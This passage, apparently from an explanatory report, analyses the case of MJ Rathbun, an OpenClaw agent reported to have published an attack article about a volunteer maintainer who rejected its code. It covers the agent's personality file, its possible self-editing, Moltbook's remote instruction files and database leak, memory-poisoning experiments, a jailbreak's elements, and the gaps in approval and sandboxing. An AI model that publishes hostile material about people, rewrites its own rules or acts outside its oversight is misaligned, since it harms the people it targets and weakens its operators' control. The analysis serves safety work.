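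Besides the soul document, the prompt includes a safety section that OpenClaw adds itself, according to the same page. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a language model designed to run on a user's own device, includes an example from October. In it, the model is told that it has "no independent goals", should pause and ask when instructions conflict, and should not manipulate anyone to expand its access. The wording in February may have been different.

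Besides its soul document, MJ Rathbun had OpenClaw's safety section and the training that the model companies give their models. A reader commenting on The Shamblog overlooked both when they argued that the agent's entire safety layer was in the soul document "and nowhere else". But if the agent wrote the article unasked, neither the safety section nor the training prevented it.

The default SOUL.md also invites the agent to edit the file, which it describes in its ending as "yours to evolve". It includes a request to tell the user about any change, but no code enforces that request either.

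### The file the operator released

MJ Rathbun's soul document opens by describing the agent as "a scientific programming God". Nine "Core Truths" follow, then a section called "The Only Real Rule", a short description of the desired style, and a section on memory.

OpenClaw reworded its default *SOUL.md* during 2026, so the table compares MJ Rathbun's file with the early default rather than the current template. AZ Computer Guru's *SOUL.md* (2026), a user's copy from 24 March, preserves a fuller early wording. An older version of OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* has much the same rules in fewer words.

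| Subject | Early default | MJ Rathbun's file | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Not a chatbot, but "becoming someone" | Not a chatbot, but "important" and a programming "God" | Changed |
| Stock phrases | Skip them and help | Never open with them; "Just fucking answer" | Changed |
| Opinions | The agent may disagree and have preferences | "Have strong opinions" and stop hedging | Changed |
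| Disputes | Nothing | "Don't stand down" when right; resist bullying by humans or AI; push back when necessary | Added |
| Finding things out | Look for the answer before asking | The same, with an expletive | Kept |
| Length | Concise or thorough, as the case requires | One sentence whenever one is enough | Changed |
| Criticism | Nothing specific | "Call things out", with "Charm over cruelty" but no sugarcoating | Added |
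| Swearing and jokes | Nothing specific | Swear when it suits the moment; be funny without forcing it | Added |
| Free speech | Nothing | Always support the First Amendment and free speech | Added |
| Public actions | Take care with them, and ask when in doubt | Nothing | Removed |
| The user's life | Behave like a guest with access to it | Nothing | Removed |
| Privacy | Keep private things private | "Don't leak private shit" | Kept |
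| Overriding rule | None | "Don't be an asshole"; apart from privacy, everything else is "fair game" | Added |
| Style | Neither a corporate drone nor a sycophant | A coding agent people would want to use, not a "slop programmer" | Changed |
| Memory and editing | Read and update the files; report changes to this one | The same | Kept |

The removals may matter as much as the additions, which readers have mostly discussed. The early default included instructions to be careful with public actions and to ask when in doubt. Both were reasons to stop before publishing an article about a stranger, and MJ Rathbun's file has neither. The default AGENTS.md had a similar rule, which would still have been in the prompt if the operator had not changed that file.

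OpenClaw has since narrowed its own rule. Under the current *SOUL.md template*, the agent should check before public actions that "nobody asked for". It is unclear how this would apply to MJ Rathbun, whose operator had asked for frequent blog posts but says they did not ask for this one.

### A likely source of the wording

Much of the file closely resembles the Molty prompt, a message in OpenClaw's personality guide for users who find their agent bland. The user pastes it into a chat, and the agent rewrites its own SOUL.md according to the prompt's eight instructions.

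Six of the nine Core Truths in MJ Rathbun's file match this prompt, often nearly word for word: the ban on stock openings and the items on strong opinions, mandatory brevity, calling things out, swearing and humor. Both texts give "that's fucking brilliant" as an example of good swearing. A seventh, on resourcefulness, comes from the default. The other two, "Don't stand down" and "Champion Free Speech", have no counterpart in the prompt or the default.

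The pronouns suggest that the agent did the rewriting. In the Molty prompt, the user writes "If I'm about to do something dumb, say so." In MJ Rathbun's file, the agent promises to speak up if "you" are about to do something dumb, although "you" means the agent nearly everywhere else in the file. In the rule on brevity, the person who gets a one-sentence answer likewise changes from "I" in the prompt to "you" in the file. A language model would make these changes if it put a user's request into its own words without adjusting the result to fit the rest of the document.

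The prompt might also explain the missing rules. Its second instruction is to delete every rule that "sounds corporate" or could appear in an employee handbook. A rule about taking care with public statements could easily appear in one, so the agent may have removed it while doing as the user asked.

This explanation is weakest on timing, because the guide is undated and the prompt may not have been available before the article appeared on 11 February. The prompt did exist before the guide, which corrects a version where the file name had turned into a web link, as happens when someone posts such a name on some websites. The agent or the operator could have used that earlier version. But if the rewrite took place between the article and the operator's statement, most of the Core Truths did not influence the article.

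If the rewrite came earlier, most of the file's bluntness was a style that OpenClaw recommended to its users in general. After the attack, the operator told the agent to act more professionally, but OpenClaw's guide lists "maintain professionalism at all times" as an example of a bad rule. However, the guide also warns users to check that the tone suits any public channels where the agent works, and MJ Rathbun worked almost entirely in public.

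### The task

The operator gave the agent a job as well as a character. According to the statement quoted in The Shamblog, the agent's main job was to be "an autonomous scientific coder" that found bugs in scientific open-source projects, fixed them and opened pull requests. It was also supposed to blog often about the work. These instructions did not require it to get any particular change accepted.

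A longer extract appears in 12 Grams of Carbon's *Tech Things*, an article by a blogger who writes as Theahura. In it, the operator adds that the agent had instructions to follow good programming practice, which it "failed" at, and that it could choose which skills to install. The agent was supposed to concentrate on coding and on "documenting the journey of being an agentic entity on GitHub", not to be a general-purpose assistant.

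That last phrase may explain the article's angle better than anything in the soul document, which never mentions discrimination, maintainers or the rights of AI contributors. A task reserved for humans was an obvious topic for an agent assigned to write about life as an AI on GitHub. The agent could still have covered the closure in a paragraph about Matplotlib's policy.

### Whether the file explains the article

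Shambaugh says it is easy to see how an agent with this soul document would write the article. He cites the instructions to have strong opinions, be resourceful, call things out and champion free speech, and the word "God" at the top. In his view, the file gave the model an identity and beliefs, and the model acted them out.

The line that fits best, "Don't stand down", is missing from that list. It applies when the agent is right, and MJ Rathbun had some grounds for thinking it was, because the benchmark favored the change and Shambaugh had not criticized the code. The line continues with a warning against letting humans "bully or intimidate" the agent. Shambaugh had done neither, but a model that misread a routine closure as prejudice would have an instruction to push back in its prompt.

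The lines Shambaugh cites are less closely related to what the agent did. In the file, being resourceful means searching for an answer before asking for help. That might encourage research into a maintainer's history, but any coding agent needs to search for answers. "Call things out" mainly concerns a user who is about to make a mistake. The First Amendment limits what the US government can do about speech and doesn't give anyone a right to have code merged. A model could take the line about it as general encouragement to publish, but that line gives no reason to write about Shambaugh.

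Other lines in the instructions conflict with the article. "Don't be an asshole" is the clearest, and "Charm over cruelty" also rules out an essay about a volunteer's supposed insecurity. The instructions made brevity mandatory, but the article was not brief. The privacy rule probably allowed the article, since the personal details came from public pages. If the agent wrote the article on its own, it followed only some of its instructions, and an explanation that quotes only the combative lines leaves this out.

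The wording of the overriding rule also made it a weak safeguard. To apply "Don't be an asshole", an agent has to recognize that what it is about to publish is unkind or unfair, whereas a rule such as "ask before posting in public" doesn't require it to judge its own behavior. The article was framed as a stand against prejudice, and a model that accepted that framing could have seen no conflict with the rule. The next words declare everything else "fair game", which removed any reason to hesitate in doubtful cases.

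Shambaugh calls the soul document "primed for drama", but says the most remarkable thing about it is "how unremarkable it is". People who want a model to misbehave usually need a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around its safety training. He reproduces one written for xAI's Grok 2, which combines a false end-of-input marker, a made-up "GODMODE" and strings of odd characters. MJ Rathbun's file is a character description in everyday English, with no such tricks.

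Theahura reaches much the same conclusion in 12 Grams of Carbon, calling the file "a very tame configuration" with no instruction to be malicious, but concedes that the lines about being a god and about free speech may have prompted the agent's behavior. Both can be true, because a file can make conflict more likely without asking for harm. "Tame" is fair compared with a jailbreak, but less so compared with OpenClaw's early default, which had a rule about public actions and no line about disputes.

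A reader who commented on The Shamblog thought the article was too different from the mild soul document and the agent's usual tone to have been written without human involvement. The reader suspected that a person upset by the rejection was role-playing through the agent. This is possible, but the difference between the document and the article is weak evidence for it. A model's training text probably includes many angry posts by programmers whose changes were rejected, so the model could write one without a detailed request.

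The agent's other behavior also limits how much the soul document can explain. By Shambaugh's account, the agent submitted code to many projects but carried out no other attacks. It apologized to him within a day, which is hard to reconcile with "Don't stand down", though the hostile reaction or a message from the operator could have outweighed that line. If the soul document contributed to the attack, it did so in combination with this particular rejection and perhaps the model in use at the time.

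### Changes to the file over time

All of this assumes that the agent had the published text in its prompt on 11 February, which nobody has established. The operator shared the document about six days after the article, called it the "current state" of SOUL.md, and wrote that it had "evolved over time by MJ Rathbun". No dated earlier versions are public.

The order of events matters most for "Don't stand down", the line about bullying. If the agent saved lessons such as "Fight back" in its files after the dispute with Shambaugh, this line could be a result of the dispute rather than a cause. According to The Shamblog, the operator does not know when this line or the one about free speech was added or changed. They are also the only two Core Truths that match neither the default nor the Molty prompt.

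Shambaugh describes two ways the file could have reached its final form. The operator may have written it nearly as it stands, in which case the attack was a predictable, if unintended, result of carelessness. Or the agent may have edited it repeatedly, with each version influencing the next. He compares this to a random walk, a series of small chance steps, steered by the original text and by what the agent encountered. The operator suspected that early exposure to Moltbook had caused some of the changes.

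The wording suggests that both a person and a model wrote the instructions. Shambaugh notes that many lines resemble AI prose, while others sound distinctly human and contain errors, such as "Your a scientific programming God!" and the misspelled "ammendment". Language models rarely make such mistakes unless they are copying someone, and the operator's own statement contains many of them. A person therefore probably wrote the free speech line, or at least the request that led to it, although the operator could not say when it appeared. "Don't stand down" has no errors and could have come from either a person or a model.

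Another clue is the file's rule that the agent must tell the operator about any edits. Shambaugh counts this rule as evidence that the operator wrote the file. If the agent had followed it, the operator would have received a message about each edit and should have had some idea when the lines were added. But an agent can ignore such a rule, and an operator who barely supervised the agent could have missed the messages.

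Shambaugh thinks the truth lies between his two scenarios: the operator wrote several lines, and the agent made some additions and edits. The similarity to the Molty prompt suggests, more specifically, that a person asked for a blunter character and the model wrote most of the new text. In that case the agent would literally have written the edit, but it would not be drift, because a human had requested it.

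Other OpenClaw agents rewrote their files often. Bau Lab's data dashboard *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which shares its name with the study, covers three agents over 22 days in February. It records 707 edits across 335 sessions, or about two per session, to text files of the type OpenClaw uses for its workspace. Of these edits, 71 were to MEMORY.md, which holds long-term notes. The total also includes edits to essays, daily logs and task lists, so it gives little indication of how often such agents alter their characters.

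### The agent's own copy

After the operator's statement, a post titled "My Internals – Before The Lights Go Out" appeared on the agent's blog with a second copy of the soul document and more of the configuration. Shambaugh found that this copy matched the operator's version except that it lacked the last several lines. He cautions that the post may be incomplete or inaccurate.

The operator's version of the file ends with the section on memory and the invitation to keep editing. If the agent's file really lacked those lines, the agent had less encouragement to rewrite its character, which would weaken the case for drift. But the agent may have left them out when it copied the text.

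The match is only modest evidence that the document is genuine. Both copies came from a blog that the operator could write to, and the agent could have copied its version from the operator's post. The agent's comment on the document's origins, "I wrote this. Or maybe it was written for me," does not help either, because the agent could not have known which was true unless its files or saved conversations recorded the edits.

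### Experiments with similar files

Nobody appears to have published a controlled test of MJ Rathbun's soul document. The closest experiment is *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), which placed thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook. The agents differed only in SOUL.md in the personality experiment, only in AGENTS.md in a second experiment, and only in the language model in a third.

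All thirteen agents had the same HEARTBEAT.md, which drove their activity on the site. The control and the agents in the personality and AGENTS.md experiments all ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, so differences between models could not explain differences in their behavior. Each agent kept one continuing session between scheduled runs, so earlier conversation could influence it alongside its soul document. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the session had room for 200,000 tokens (pieces of text, usually shorter than a word).

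The agents in the experiment could not edit their own soul documents, and the paper gives the MJ Rathbun case as the reason. The paper says Shambaugh "documented" personality drift, which is too strong, since he presented drift as one possible explanation. Locking the file makes it easier to measure what a given character does, but the experiment therefore cannot show whether an agent free to edit the file would have added a line like "Don't stand down".

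Researchers could adapt this design to the Matplotlib case. They would give many new agents the same task and the same rejection, then count how many wrote about the maintainer and in what tone. Some agents would have OpenClaw's early default, some MJ Rathbun's file, and some that file without the two unexplained lines. The test would need to be repeated with several models, because MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models and has not said which one was in use when the article appeared.

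## What Moltbook is and what part it played

Moltbook is a discussion site laid out like Reddit. Its accounts write posts, comment on them and vote them up or down in topic groups called submolts. Human visitors are only supposed to read. Unlike OpenClaw, Moltbook doesn't run agents. OpenClaw agents can work without visiting the site, and a program can post there without OpenClaw if it sends the right requests.

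OpenClaw and Moltbook became widely known at about the same time, and people often confuse them. In the first post on The Shamblog, Shambaugh describes both as places "where people give AI agents initial personalities" and let them loose, but people do that only with OpenClaw.

### How an agent joins and takes part

Two days after Moltbook launched, Willison's *Moltbook is the most interesting place on the internet right now* (2026) described how agents join. The owner sends the agent a link to a skill file on Moltbook's website. The agent reads the file and runs its commands, which copy the skill to the agent's computer and register an account through Moltbook's API, the interface that lets programs use the site. Moltbook then generates a key for the agent, as Okta's *Agents run amok* explains. The key is an access token like the one for GitHub, but it works only on Moltbook.

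The agent passes its owner a claim link, and the owner posts on X to confirm that the account is theirs. This ties the agent to an X account, but it does not show who the owner is or that a language model writes the agent's posts.

The skill also includes a few lines for the agent to add to HEARTBEAT.md, its checklist for timed runs. If at least four hours have passed since the last visit, the agent downloads another instruction file from Moltbook, follows it and notes the time. OpenClaw's default heartbeat is every 30 minutes, so under this rule most heartbeats would pass without a visit, although Schlicht has said that agents check the site about every 30 minutes. During a visit, recent posts enter the model's prompt as text, and the model can respond with commands that post, comment or vote.

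Agents fetch the instruction file again on each visit, so whoever controls the website can change what they all do the next time they visit. Willison wrote that people had better hope the owner never abused this control and nobody broke into the site.

### The exposed database

Outsiders could alter the site within days of its launch. An AI had written the site's code from Schlicht's description of what he wanted. On 31 January 404 Media reported that a badly configured database let anyone take control of any agent's account and post as that agent.

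The security company Wiz found the same fault independently. According to Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook*, the code the site sent to every visitor's browser contained a key to its database. That is normal for Supabase, which hosted the database, as long as there are rules on who may read or change each row. Moltbook had no such rules, so anyone with the key could read about 1.5 million agents' keys, 35,000 email addresses and the agents' private messages, a few of which contained keys to OpenAI accounts. They could also rewrite posts, which Wiz confirmed by changing one.

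Wiz contacted Schlicht's team at 21:48 UTC on 31 January, and the team made the last fix at 01:00 the next morning. Until then, anyone could have posted under an agent's name, and an outsider could have shown any text to the agents that read the site.

The database listed about 17,000 human owners for the 1.5 million agents, an average of 88 agents each. Wiz concluded that the network "was largely humans operating fleets of bots". But the average is misleading, because Wiz researcher Gal Nagli told reporters that he had his own agent register a million accounts (Fortune, 2026). If the total includes those, everyone else had about 500,000 agents, or 29 per owner.

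Most of the registered accounts had also written nothing. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, collected posts and comments up to 10 February and found them from only 55,932 accounts, less than 4% of the number registered.

### How much the agents wrote by themselves

At first, nothing stopped a person from posting directly. Reece Rogers, a reporter for Wired, did it in early February by copying the commands meant for agents. Wiz found that a single ordinary web request was enough. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Lessons from Moltbook*, the poster behind an account might be a genuine agent, a hijacked one, a person's script, or a person. A genuine agent may also post something because its owner told it to, which is the hardest case to recognize from outside.

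Shambaugh cites a Tsinghua University study for an estimate that "54% of moltbook activity came from humans masquerading as bots", but he adds that it is unclear whether this means people prompting agents or something more manual. The study is almost certainly Li's, which has a figure of 54.8% for something much narrower.

Li measured how regularly each account posted using the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the intervals between posts divided by their mean. An account with intervals of 4, 4, 5, 4 and 3 hours scores 0.16, while one with intervals of 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5 and 17.5 hours scores 1.69, though both average four hours. Li reasoned that a timer produces regular posts and that a person who steps in makes them irregular, and so classed accounts scoring below 0.5 as autonomous and those scoring above 1 as human-influenced.

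Li scored only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts. Of these, 15.3% scored below 0.5, 54.8% scored above 1, and the rest fell in between. The 54.8% is a share of scored accounts, which leaves out 82% of the accounts in the data. The regular accounts posted about twice as often as the irregular ones, so the share of posts could be quite different. "Human-influenced" also covers an owner who asks a real agent to write about something, which is very different from a human posing as a bot.

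Timing is an uncertain guide to human involvement in any case. An agent may post irregularly without human prompting because it finds nothing worth posting on most visits, or because its owner switches the computer off at night. A single long break can raise the score considerably. An agent with twenty intervals of exactly four hours and one of 44 hours would score above 1.4. Regular posting doesn't prove independence either, since an ordinary script can produce it. Li's regular accounts made a median of 11.3 posts a day, which fits poorly with a skill that allows at most six visits a day.

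Li had no posts of known origin to test the method on, and relied mainly on an outage. Moltbook went offline after the database leak and reset every agent's key, so owners had to reconnect them. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% were irregular, and Li takes this as a sign that people were behind them. But Li also says that regular accounts made up a high share in the following days because those agents didn't need reconnecting. At least one of these explanations must be wrong. Li also says the outage lasted 44 hours, but the start and end times in the paper, 17:35 UTC on 31 January and 13:25 on 3 February, are nearly 68 hours apart.

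The study is good evidence that much of the posting on Moltbook did not follow a steady timer, but only weak evidence for any particular percentage of human control.

Li also looked for the first post on each of six themes that had made headlines, among them AI consciousness and "Crustafarianism", a religion about crustaceans. None of the six began with a clearly regular account. People may well have started some of them, but a model can arrive at such subjects without much help. Astral Codex Ten's *Best Of Moltbook* says that when copies of Claude talk to each other for too long, the conversation turns to consciousness.

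Some of the famous material never appeared on the site. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy called Moltbook "the most incredible sci-fi takeoff-adjacent thing" he had seen recently, but the screenshots he was quoting turned out to be fake, according to Platformer's *Five ways of thinking about Moltbook*. The volume of comments is also a poor guide to how many agents were talking. Four accounts wrote 32% of the comments in Li's initial collection, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two of the four commented on the same post, their comments were typically 12 seconds apart.

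### The puzzle, the sale and the site today

By 18 February Moltbook had added a puzzle meant to keep humans out. Before a post goes up, the account has to solve a lobster-themed arithmetic problem in garbled text, within a time limit that suits a language model better than a person. Critics pointed out that a person can write a script that sends the puzzle to a language model. The puzzle also doesn't stop owners from dictating posts, because their agents can solve it.

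Meta bought Moltbook on 10 March 2026 for an undisclosed sum and said the team would join its Superintelligence Labs division. The site is still running. On 6 June it claimed to have 2,895,874 registered agents and described 206,839 of them (about 7%) as human-verified.

Moltbook may now require more of owners than it did at the start. In an undated log on ChatBotKit, one agent recorded that Moltbook rejected all its posts, comments and votes until the agent's owner set up access to a dashboard. But one agent's log is weak evidence of a general rule.

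### MJ Rathbun's time on the site

The operator has said little about the agent's early visits to Moltbook, except that it absorbed what it read there, according to The Shamblog. Nobody has published the dates of its visits or anything it wrote there.

Moltbook opened only 13 days before the pull request. By Li's dates, the site was down for almost three of those days, and keys issued before the outage no longer worked afterwards. If the operator had connected the agent before the outage, it could have returned only if someone reconnected it. Li classed 629 accounts as autonomous in the initial period, and 474 of them posted nothing in the days after that period.

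No one has publicly identified a Moltbook account as the agent's. PC Gamer reported that Shambaugh had found one linked to the agent, but The Shamblog's analysis of the agent's activity uses GitHub data and doesn't name a Moltbook account. Web searches for the agent's names don't find one either.

A Moltbook account with the right name would not prove that it belonged to the agent either. Someone created a cryptocurrency called RATHBUN within two hours of the story taking off on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, and a copycat Moltbook account would have been just as easy to make. A convincing match would need posts from before 11 February and a claim from an X account that belonged to the agent or its operator. Even then, someone else could have written any posts from before the database repair, because the agent's key would have been among those exposed.

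The agent did not need Moltbook for anything it did to Shambaugh, because the code, the research and the article required only GitHub and the open web. Pursuit's *What the Moltbook experiment is teaching us about AI*, an article from the University of Melbourne, argues that Moltbook itself is less of a danger than agents that run semi-autonomously without meaningful human attention. The way the attack was carried out supports that view.

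### Whether reading Moltbook changed the agent

Moltbook could still have contributed indirectly. The operator wrote of Moltbook, "I assume that is where some configuration drift occurred". For such drift to have shaped the article, the agent must have written something from its visits into its memory or its soul document, and a run several days later must have loaded that text and acted on it.

*Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*, published in March, tested a similar sequence. The researchers built a private copy of Moltbook from its open-source code so no outside agent would read their false posts. They ran five OpenClaw agents on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 and gave each a different character in SOUL.md.

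During a heartbeat, an agent read a post with a misleading claim on one of nine subjects. Three posts recommended software versions with known security flaws, three favored fictional financial products with hidden weaknesses, and three cited nonexistent academic papers. The researchers then gave the agent an ordinary task on the same subject and counted how often it relied on the claim.

When the task came in the same conversation, the agent's character made a large difference. Without web search, and under the conditions that most favored the false claim, the bold agent relied on the claim in 61% of tasks and the skeptical agent in 17%. MJ Rathbun's soul document, which includes the instruction to "stop hedging", seems closer to the bold character, although the researchers did not test anything close to the whole file.

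Any influence on the Shambaugh post would probably have had to last longer than one conversation. To test this, the researchers gave the agents unrelated tasks, asked them with varying firmness to save notes, and then gave them the test task in a new conversation. In one setup the agent had read only the misleading post, and in the other it had browsed 20 posts, 19 of which were harmless. The table gives the results without web search.

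| Request to save notes | One post: claim saved | One post: agent misled later | Twenty posts: claim saved | Twenty posts: agent misled later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Casual hint | 26.7% | 17.8% | 8.9% | 4.4% |
| Polite request | 40.0% | 24.4% | 17.8% | 11.1% |
| Direct instruction | 64.4% | 42.2% | 13.3% | 6.7% |
| Explicit request to review the session and update MEMORY.md | 91.1% | 75.6% | 28.9% | 17.8% |

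These percentages are consistent with 45 runs per cell, so the 17.8% at the bottom right would be eight runs. Access to web search lowered the 17.8% to 11.1%, and the 75.6% for a single post to 42.2%.

The setup with 20 posts most closely resembles an agent that browses a forum and does something else days later. It shows that what an agent reads this way can affect its later behavior, but that most of it has no effect. The top row counts against the operator's guess, because the agents saved none of the false claims unless a user asked them to save something. The operator described sending short messages about code and blog updates, and did not mention asking the agent to keep notes on Moltbook. But MJ Rathbun's soul document included an instruction to update its files, and an agent that runs for days has many more chances to do so than one in a brief test.

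The agent's version of OpenClaw probably behaved much like the January release used in the experiment, because the proposal to trim saved heartbeat exchanges dates from 16 February, five days after the article. The agent's schedule may have differed more from the experiment's. If its reminders ran as isolated cron jobs, material from Moltbook could have reached them only through the agent's files.

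The larger difference from the MJ Rathbun case is that the experiment measured whether agents repeated false information about software, finance and academic papers. It did not measure whether they became more combative, rewrote their own soul documents or attacked someone who had refused them. It also used a single model, while MJ Rathbun's operator switched between several.

Hostility to humans was not a common subject on Moltbook either. Li's keyword search found anti-human content in 0.43% of posts before the outage and 0.06% after it, compared with 10.2% and 4.0% for posts about consciousness. Popular posts reach more readers, so these shares may understate how much of either an agent saw. Still, a typical visit would have exposed MJ Rathbun to far more talk about being an AI than attacks on people. Such talk is closer to the article's complaint about prejudice against AI contributors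 than to its speculation about Shambaugh's insecurity.

The agent's files would be much better evidence than any experiment. Before the operator came forward, Shambaugh asked to see the history of SOUL.md, but the operator released only its latest version. Daily logs from before 11 February, if the agent kept them, could show whether it noted anything from Moltbook and what it did with the notes.

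## Human approval, sandboxing and supervision

MJ Rathbun's operator said that the agent ran in a sandbox. A sandbox limits which files, programs and networks an agent can reach but lets it act freely within those limits, so it does not by itself keep the agent under control. Approval and monitoring are separate safeguards. Approval holds an action until a person allows it, and monitoring records what the agent has done so that someone can review it later and step in.

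According to OpenAI's documentation page *Sandbox*, its coding agent Codex works without interruption while a task stays inside the sandbox, and asks for human approval when the task needs something outside it. OpenClaw offered approval, sandboxing and supervision in early 2026, but by default it ran commands without approval and outside any sandbox.

### What OpenClaw offered in early 2026

OpenClaw's approval setting is called execution approvals, which *Exec approvals* (2026), from 19 February, compares to a "safety interlock". A command runs only if the general policy and the list of permitted programs both allow it and, where the settings require it, the user approves. OpenClaw can be set to ask the user every time, only when a program is missing from the list, or never. Moltbot could also forward the requests to the owner's private messages on Discord, with buttons to allow the command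 once, allow it always or deny it.

The default settings were less strict than they looked. According to OpenClaw's *Exec Tool* (2026), commands went to the sandbox by default, and OpenClaw asked the user about programs not on the list. But sandboxing was off by default, so commands meant for the sandbox ran directly on the computer and did not require approval. To get approval requests, an operator had to explicitly direct commands to the Gateway's computer and set up approvals there. The warning about this dates from 26 January, five days before MJ Rathbun's GitHub account appeared.

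The list of permitted programs also didn't distinguish between different uses of the same program. An operator who always allowed git so that the agent could save its work also allowed `git push`, which published the blog. Likewise, allowing gh let the agent both read a discussion and post in it.

The sandbox was a Docker container, an isolated environment that can access only the files and networks its settings allow. Clawdbot's *Sandboxing*, a page from January, describes it as optional and imperfect, but useful for limiting the damage "when the model does something dumb". When the sandbox was turned on, the agent's tools by default worked in a separate folder instead of the real workspace, and the container had no network connection.

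One of the sandbox's modes put every session in a container except the main one, so that ordinary chats could still use the whole computer. Heartbeats, the agent's unattended half-hourly runs, also take place in the main session. An operator who chose this mode would have isolated the agent's group chats but let its heartbeats act directly on the machine.

OpenClaw saved conversations and logs for monitoring, which the agent could alter. In March, Ge rated OpenClaw's sandboxing and logging as partial. Ge gave its built-in checks on tool use the lowest rating, "None", because SOUL.md is only a request that the model behave. Execution approvals and lists of forbidden tools work regardless of what the model writes, so that rating seems too harsh. But neither checks that each action fits the agent's assigned task, which was mainly what Ge was looking for.

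OpenClaw's *clawdbot 2026.1.8* (2026), the notes for a January release, announced that incoming direct messages were now locked down by default, which made it harder for a stranger to give orders to someone else's agent. OpenClaw's *Security* (2026), a guide from the same month, advised users to decide who could talk to the agent, where it could act and what it could touch, and acknowledged that no setup was perfectly secure. IMDA, the Singapore government agency that regulates media and digital technology, described OpenClaw's built-in security controls as limited and told users to be ready to add their own.

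### The operator's arrangements

The operator ran OpenClaw in a sandboxed virtual machine, a simulated computer inside a real one, and gave the agent its own accounts. Unlike OpenClaw's own sandbox, a virtual machine can hold the whole installation, including the Gateway. The agent may have free use of everything inside the virtual machine. The published statement does not mention whether the operator also turned on containers or execution approvals.

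According to The Shamblog, the virtual machine was meant to keep the operator's personal data from leaking. It was a sensible way to do that. If the agent had deleted files or exposed a password, the damage would have been limited mostly to a machine and accounts that the operator could replace. But it didn't protect Shambaugh or anyone else, because the agent's job was to send code and text to other people's projects.

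The operator also switched between models from several companies, so, according to Shambaugh's summary, no one company had the full picture of what the agent was doing. Model companies can check requests for misuse without relying on the operator. Switching would have made a pattern over several days harder to see. It would have hidden less of any single run, because OpenClaw sends the standing instructions and the conversation so far with every model call. If one model wrote the article, the company running it probably received the soul document and Shambaugh's comment along with the draft. It is unclear from the summary whether the operator wanted to avoid scrutiny. People also switch models to save money or to compare them.

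The operator supervised the agent day to day through short messages. The operator gave examples such as "what code did you fix?", "any blog updates?" and "respond how you want". When the agent reported a comment on a pull request, the operator usually answered "you respond, dont ask me".

That last answer suggests that the agent had been bringing comments to the operator before replying, an informal approval step, and that the operator told it to stop. The operator could do this without changing any setting in OpenClaw. The operator does not give dates for these messages, so it is unclear whether the agent received this answer before Shambaugh closed the pull request.

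The operator almost certainly left out the word "not" in the statement's sentence "I did tell it what to say or how to respond", which taken literally reads like a confession. The sentence comes between a denial of having ordered the attack and a denial of having reviewed the article, and the statement has many similar errors. This doesn't establish whether the intended denial is true.

After the article appeared, the agent sent the operator messages about the negative reaction. The operator therefore knew something had gone wrong, but replied only that the agent should act more professionally. The agent ran for six more days, and the operator did not explain why. Shambaugh suspects the operator was too interested in the experiment's outcome to end it.

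### The same evening with other safeguards

The table compares what would probably have happened to the article if the agent had behaved the same way under different safeguards. The figures for human attention are rough estimates based on the agent's known activity.

| Safeguard | Article stopped? | Human attention |
|---|---|---|
| Sandbox with access to GitHub | No | None after setup |
| Sandbox with no network | Yes, along with the pull request | None after setup |
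| Approval for every command | Yes, if the operator opened the file before allowing the push | At least one request every 15 minutes, day and night |
| Approval for publishing only | Yes, if the operator read the article and refused | About 20 minutes a day for the blog, plus comments and pull requests |
| Daily review | No, but the operator could have removed it within a day | About 20 minutes a day for the blog |

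The first row is close to what the operator had. A stricter sandbox that blocked every website except GitHub would have made no difference, because GitHub also hosted the blog. Running the agent in OpenClaw's container without network access would have prevented the article, but it would also have prevented everything else the operator wanted the agent to do online.

Approval for every command would have required the most attention. If the agent checked its pull requests every 30 minutes, the default heartbeat interval, and each check took two commands (one to read a discussion and one to answer), there would have been 32 approval requests in the eight hours of activity before the article and 236 over the full 59 hours. Writing code would have added many more, since every search, test and saved change can be a separate command.

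People stop reading requests that arrive this often. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code calls this approval fatigue and gives it as a reason to use a sandbox, where safe commands need no approval. Even an attentive operator could have missed the article. OpenClaw's execution approvals cover shell commands, but it has a separate tool for writing files. If the agent wrote the article with that tool, the operator would have seen a request to run `git push`, which looks the same whether the post is harmless or an attack.

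A sleeping operator would have been less of a problem. OpenClaw does not make the agent wait for an answer, so the agent could have continued with other work. The unanswered request would probably have timed out, leaving the article unpublished.

Requiring human approval only for publishing would have suited this agent best. It could have read code, run tests and drafted changes all night, with a person reviewing only what it was about to publish. The blog had 26 posts in five days. If they averaged 1,000 words, close to the length of the article about Shambaugh, reading them at 250 words a minute would have taken about 20 minutes a day. Reviewing comments and pull requests would have taken more time, but it would have been necessary because the agent could otherwise have posted the same attack as a comment.

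This was awkward to set up in February because OpenClaw's list could not allow `git commit` while holding `git push` for approval. The operator could have required approval for every use of git and gh, but that would have brought back much of the interruption. A GitHub rule requiring a second account to approve changes to the blog would have been simpler, but it would not have covered comments on other people's projects.

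Human approval also depends on how carefully the person reviews what they approve. An operator who answered "respond how you want" might have approved the article after a glance, or without opening it. Still, a 1,100-word article about a named volunteer is hard to mistake for a routine update.

Daily review would have come too late to prevent publication, and Shambaugh could have read the article within minutes of the agent's comment. But his own account, which brought the affair to a wide audience, appeared about 35 hours after that comment, so an operator who read the blog once a day could have removed the article and apologized first. The operator had something close to daily review, because the blog was public and the agent sent messages about the reaction. This was enough to inform the operator, who left the article online.

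Software could do some of the checking instead of a person. Ge tested using a second language model as a judge that compares each proposed action with the agent's task and blocks those that don't fit. Five such judges blocked between 93% and 98.5% of malicious actions caused by planted instructions or false data. However, Ge calculated that if one action in 100 were malicious, fewer than a quarter of the best local judge's alarms would be correct, so a person checking every alarm would still see many false ones.

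Such a judge probably would not have caught the article. Ge's test cases were attacks by outsiders that diverted the agent from its task, whereas MJ Rathbun's task included blogging about its activity on GitHub. A judge would have needed a rule on writing about real people, and would have had to recognize that the article was unfair.

### Agents of Chaos

*Agents of Chaos*, released in February 2026, is the fullest study of how OpenClaw agents behave around people. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six agents fail. Four agents used Kimi K2.5 and two used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each ran on its own virtual machine, had an email account and access to a private Discord server, and could run any shell command. The team kept the agents off personal computers, as MJ Rathbun's operator did, but did not restrict their tools.

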